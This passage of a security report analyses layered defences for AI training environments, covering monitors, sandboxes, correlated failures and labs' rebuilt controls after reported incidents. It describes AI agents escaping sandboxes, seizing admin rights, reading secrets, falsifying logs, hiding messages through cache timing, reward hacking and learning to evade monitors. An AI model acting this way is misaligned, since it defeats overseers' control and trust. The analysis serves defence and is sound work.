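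Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, accepts restricting disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues that people trust today's methods because experts have spent decades openly trying to break them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she expects a pause to leave defenders knowing less while their adversaries carry on. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography.

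The best evidence for her view is that two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. A third team could do the same and might not tell anyone. That weakens the case for a pause more than the case for keeping the methods secret, because even a year's head start would let many organisations replace what they use. The fear of theft is reasonable, but it is a reason to guard the research as closely as model weights. The companies report that they have tightened security around their most capable models.

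Secrecy made the public warning harder to understand. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Many readers feared that AI had broken encryption, but Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that it had.

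Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, finds a better model in the November case. Anthropic first showed its lattice results to several cryptographers in private. When it published them, an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, was ready with an assessment that no standard in use was broken in practice. Even so, the group's new website set off rumours by promising a statement before there was anything to read. Knodel advises that officials and journalists should sometimes wait.

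Independent reviewers could examine the December weaknesses under the same secrecy, and their verdict would reassure people who don't want to rely only on the companies and the government. Meanwhile, defenders can apply a remedy without knowing the method of attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks which encryption methods to find and remove. The list may give attackers a hint about where to look, but without it operators would not know what to replace first.

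Neither company has given a date or condition for publishing the methods. Software makers usually work to a deadline, and two months was enough for PHP. For cryptography, a reasonable condition might be that the most important systems have moved to the new standards, though someone would have to decide which systems those are and check that they have moved.

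## How network, host and application defences combine

An organisation that receives a warning has to act on it somewhere, such as its network filter, its machines' settings or the program that runs its agents. The table sorts the controls from all three practices by where they work and what they do. In the table, "prevent" means keeping an attack out and "limit" means reducing the damage after it gets in.

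| Level | Prevent | Detect | Limit | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Default deny, a read-only package mirror with no internet access, blocks on addresses from shared warnings | Alerts on refused connections and unusual outbound traffic, searches of old logs for shared indicators | Separate networks for separate jobs, a cap on outgoing data | Cut every connection, rebuild the permitted services |
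| Host | A virtual machine or restricted process, prompt patches, encrypted files with the key kept elsewhere | Sensors for programs that gain extra rights, hash checks on stored files | Accounts that can open only one folder, credentials that soon expire | Discard the machine and start a new one, restore weights that match a signed manifest |
| Application | Tools with narrow inputs, an approved package list, signature checks before a model loads | A monitor of the model's reasoning and actions, tests that other organisations have shared | Read-only accounts, a credential broker, human approval for payments and deletions | End the run, undo file changes, go back to an earlier model |

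Sandboxing accounts for most of the entries for preventing and limiting attacks. Threat intelligence mostly helps with detection, and secure storage matters most for recovery, because operators can restore data only from a clean copy.

The controls in the table are weakest at recovery. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated them. The rollback worked because everything affected belonged to Anthropic. None of the controls in the table can recall copied weights or an email that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

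Some attacks also get past most of the defences in the table. Only application-level defences can stop an agent from emailing the sales figures to a competitor, and only limits help against a poisoned model with a valid signature.

Two companies could fill in the whole table and have very different protection, because some of the controls listed may be weak. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that grades sandbox controls by how hard they are to switch off. A control scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the program inside the sandbox can ignore it, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is part of the system's structure.

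### What three layers are worth

The usual argument for layers is arithmetic, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field's law and technology, complains that almost nobody works out what a layer is worth. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a network filter misses 10% of attacks, a virtual machine fails to contain 20% and a monitor misses 5%. If the three fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is

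P = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Independence means that getting past the filter makes an attack no more likely to get past the virtual machine. A **common-cause failure**, one event that defeats several controls at once, breaks that assumption. Suppose that in 2% of attempts the attacker has an administrator's password that turns off both the filter and the virtual machine's isolation. Only the monitor is left, so these attempts add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% to the total. The other 98% face all three layers as before and add just under 0.1%, which brings the total to about 0.2%.

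If each attempt independently has probability P of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Over 1,000 attempts, that is about 63% without the shared password and 86% with it. A thousand attempts is not many for AI agents, since about 1,200 agents used the main message board in OpenAI's July incident.

With the same invented figures, halving the miss rates of both the filter and the virtual machine reduces the total only to 0.12%, because neither helps when the attacker has the password. Halving the monitor's miss rate alone reduces it to 0.10%. Getting rid of the shared password has the same effect and would probably cost much less.

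### How independent real layers are

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for programs that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which a checker should block. One checker used 174 fixed rules to search the text of each action for suspicious patterns. The others used AI models to judge the actions.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% let 5.2% past together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

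Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, n = ln P / ln g, where P is the share of attacks that got past every layer and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to about two independent layers, and the two judges to about 1.3.

Using judge models from different companies may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces the problem to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people wrote separately from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated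 the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and also found substantial shared failures. Other work that the paper cites found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for having one strong model monitor another.

A layer's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added a pack of cloud-service rules to the rule list, which cut the list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions it only referred to a human as misses). But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those actions, although it missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself.

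These results somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because nobody was trying to evade them. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they were not written for.

### An attacker who learns

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. With the invented figures, an attacker who must beat all three layers in a single attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can keep the progress made at each layer needs about 10 attempts to pass the filter, 5 to escape the virtual machine and 20 to get past the monitor, or 35 in all. This assumes that nobody responds to the failed attempts.

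Rebuilding the environment after every run removes an attacker's foothold, but not what it has learned if it can store notes somewhere that survives the rebuild. OpenAI's agents kept their gains this way, for instance by reusing keys that earlier agents had left in the package service. Once one attempt has succeeded, the next will usually succeed too until somebody fixes the vulnerability.

Adaptive attackers also make tests hard to interpret. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) deals with prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. An adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each defence, and the one that beats a filter may fail against a second model that guards the first. In a deployed system, a single prompt has to get past every layer. Testing each layer alone therefore does not show how the whole system will perform, which could be better or worse than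 the separate results suggest.

### The defences that OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt

OpenAI concluded from the events of July that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Its old environment fell short of this because administrator rights over a cluster (a group of machines run as one) also controlled part of the network boundary. On 19 July, agents that had gained these rights created load balancers, which can let in traffic from the internet, in OpenAI's cloud account.

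Anthropic's staff mistakenly believed the test machines were offline, and this error both left the network open and misinformed the models.

| Rebuilt control | Common cause it addresses | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two network controls at OpenAI, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster | One flaw or one stolen administrator account opens the only barrier | Whether both depend on a shared service, such as the one that looks up names |
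| Virtual machines at OpenAI, stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests at Anthropic | One kernel flaw exposes every job on a machine | Unknown flaws in the virtual machine software, and hardware that several jobs share |
| Isolated or replaced supporting services at OpenAI, fewer shared internal services at Anthropic | Every run depends on one service and one credential | Whether the replacements become the new shared route |
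| Monitoring that works outside the sandbox, at both | An escape also leaves the operator unaware of it | Models that hide their intentions, or share the monitor's blind spots |
| Fast shutdown, at both | Nothing stops until a few busy people agree on what an alert means | How responders cope with many alerts at once |

In September, network controls failed to stop a model in training from reaching the live internet through a misconfiguration in the name look-up system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a good example of different kinds of defence working together, although the model was already online when the alert came.

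According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI paused its frontier training that month and restarted it on 1 October without internet access. Its agents now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new design. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. Engadget explains that they passed the messages by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. Virtual machines with separate kernels can still share a cache.

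OpenAI reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products. For the messages, it added monitoring checks that look for models trying to collaborate, so it seems to rely on detection there. These escapes show that good configuration is not enough against the strongest models, although July might have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, as Coder's chief executive argues.

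OpenAI's monitoring has three stages. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read whole transcripts to decide whether a person should step in. When OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped.

A replay cannot show how those agents would have behaved if they had suspected such a monitor was in use. The reviewer models may also share blind spots with the models they review, as Yang's judges did with each other. The probes are probably the most independent of the three because they do not rely on what a model writes.

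OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause under that rule on 19 July would probably have stopped agents from reading OpenAI's stored secrets, which they did more than two hours after the alert. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

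Anthropic's monitor reacts faster because it blocks a suspicious action before the action runs. Anthropic had to change the version it uses in training, because a model punished every time the monitor flagged an action might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. One training run would then weaken two layers of defence. Some of Anthropic's riskiest training environments were still paused at the end of August.

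OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that sandboxing alone should not have to contain highly capable models. The company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment once people use it. Calculating how much protection these controls give together would require knowing how often an attack that beats one also beats the next, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that figure.

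### From a finding to a rule or a test

The practices also provide useful information for one another. The sandbox escapes that OpenAI's models found were reported to the makers of the virtual machine software, whose other customers can now install the fixes. Anthropic used details from OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack to simulate it and test its own models. The account also prompted the search that led to the checks Anthropic now asks of outside testers.

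Defenders can turn a warning into a filter rule or a test, and the test usually stays useful for longer. OpenAI's July blocks on its package service worked for about two days before agents found a different flaw. A test that asks the model to find any way out of the sandbox can find flaws that nobody has listed yet.

Both depend on logs that the attacker cannot change. OpenAI could replay the July attack only because it still had the records. Some of its agents tried to falsify their records, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the copies that its graders and monitors read.

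The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, gives an example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) of an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The remedy is to give agents no write access to logs and to hold any request to delete them until a person approves.

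### Attacks with no published defence

Some attacks have no control designed for them. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by which of seven parts of an agent system an attack targets and by how long it takes to work. It may work at once, later in the same session or in a later session. In the slowest group, the harm has no time limit, as with a backdoor planted in training. Of the resulting 28 categories, seven have no published defence, and researchers have already documented attacks in three of those seven:

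- attacks of the slowest kind through an agent's tools
- attacks of the slowest kind on cooperation between agents
- attacks from outside components, such as packages and tool servers, that take effect in a later session

These counts are rough. Chu classified the papers alone and does not claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper. Two of the three categories each rest on a single attack paper. The survey also leaves out most company advisories and hacker-conference talks, where some defences may have appeared first.

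But the coverage could also be worse than it looks. Chu counts a category as covered if any method is claimed to cover it. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant, so nobody can yet measure whether defences against such attacks work.

General controls still help in the empty categories, as default deny does against a dormant backdoor that has to download a script.

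### The case against more layers

The main drawback of the rebuilt designs was lost time. OpenAI stopped frontier training for part of a month, and Anthropic held back its riskier training for several weeks. Layers also produce false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates three detectors that each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless events. Together they raise at least one on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of those events.

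When simulated analysts reviewed every alert instead of about an eighth of them, false alarms that led to action fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. The share of attacks caught also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts wrongly dismissed one real attack in ten. These figures are illustrative, and the model assumes that layers fail independently and that automatic responses always work. Even without those assumptions, every extra detector adds false alarms unless it fires only when another already has.

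Each layer also adds complexity and more software to attack. OpenAI's package service, itself partly a security measure, became the way out. OpenAI says gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looked dangerous. Its answer is to have AI agents test the boundaries continually, which catches such changes sooner but adds another powerful system to contain.

Yang's rule pack is the clearest case of false confidence, because a team that bought it would have seen its score improve while the whole system caught no more attacks. Five of Yang's conclusions also reversed depending on whether sending an action to a human counted as stopping it. It shouldn't count if the human approves requests without reading them.

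All three objections are good reasons to remove a layer that resembles an existing one, but they are much weaker against a different kind of layer, such as a fixed rule alongside an AI judge. An operator can find out whether a layer duplicates another by switching it off in a test and counting the attacks that then get through.

### What governments recommend

CISA (2026) announced the allied guidance on AI agents on 1 May, on behalf of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It recommends layered defence throughout, and most of its main points have a counterpart in what the two companies have built:

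| Recommendation | Closest match at OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Isolate agents and separate the high-risk ones | Virtual machines and two network controls at OpenAI, stronger isolation for high-risk tests at Anthropic |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Records for OpenAI's monitors that the agents' tampering did not reach |
| Use several independent monitoring systems | OpenAI's probes, reviewer models and investigating agents, all run by OpenAI |
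| Test agents in sandboxes and attack them deliberately | Both companies' use of their own models to attempt escapes |
| Compile threat information with developers and governments | Public incident reports |
| Keep versions and be able to return to a good one | Anthropic's return to an earlier checkpoint in February |

The guidance came out before the July incidents. On 27 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice about attackers who use AI, recommending patching quickly and layering defences. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Directorate (2026) again recommended overlapping layers and added that AI-specific measures should complement, not replace, established security practices.

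The allied guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible for a company adopting its first agent, but it does not help a laboratory that tests hacking ability. The Australian advice of November on testing environments is intended for such laboratories.

The agencies warn that complexity itself creates risk, but they list more than 100 practices and give little indication of which matter most. Their suggestion that redundant agents check each other's outputs looks weak in light of Yang's results. If the agents run on similar models, the second adds much less than it appears to, and pairing an agent with a fixed rule would often work better.

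The guidance's advice to study the system as a whole, using System Theoretic Process Analysis, is more useful for finding common causes. This method looks for hazards in each component and in how components interact. Engineers who had examined OpenAI's package service this way in the spring might have noticed its shared credential and its route to the internet.
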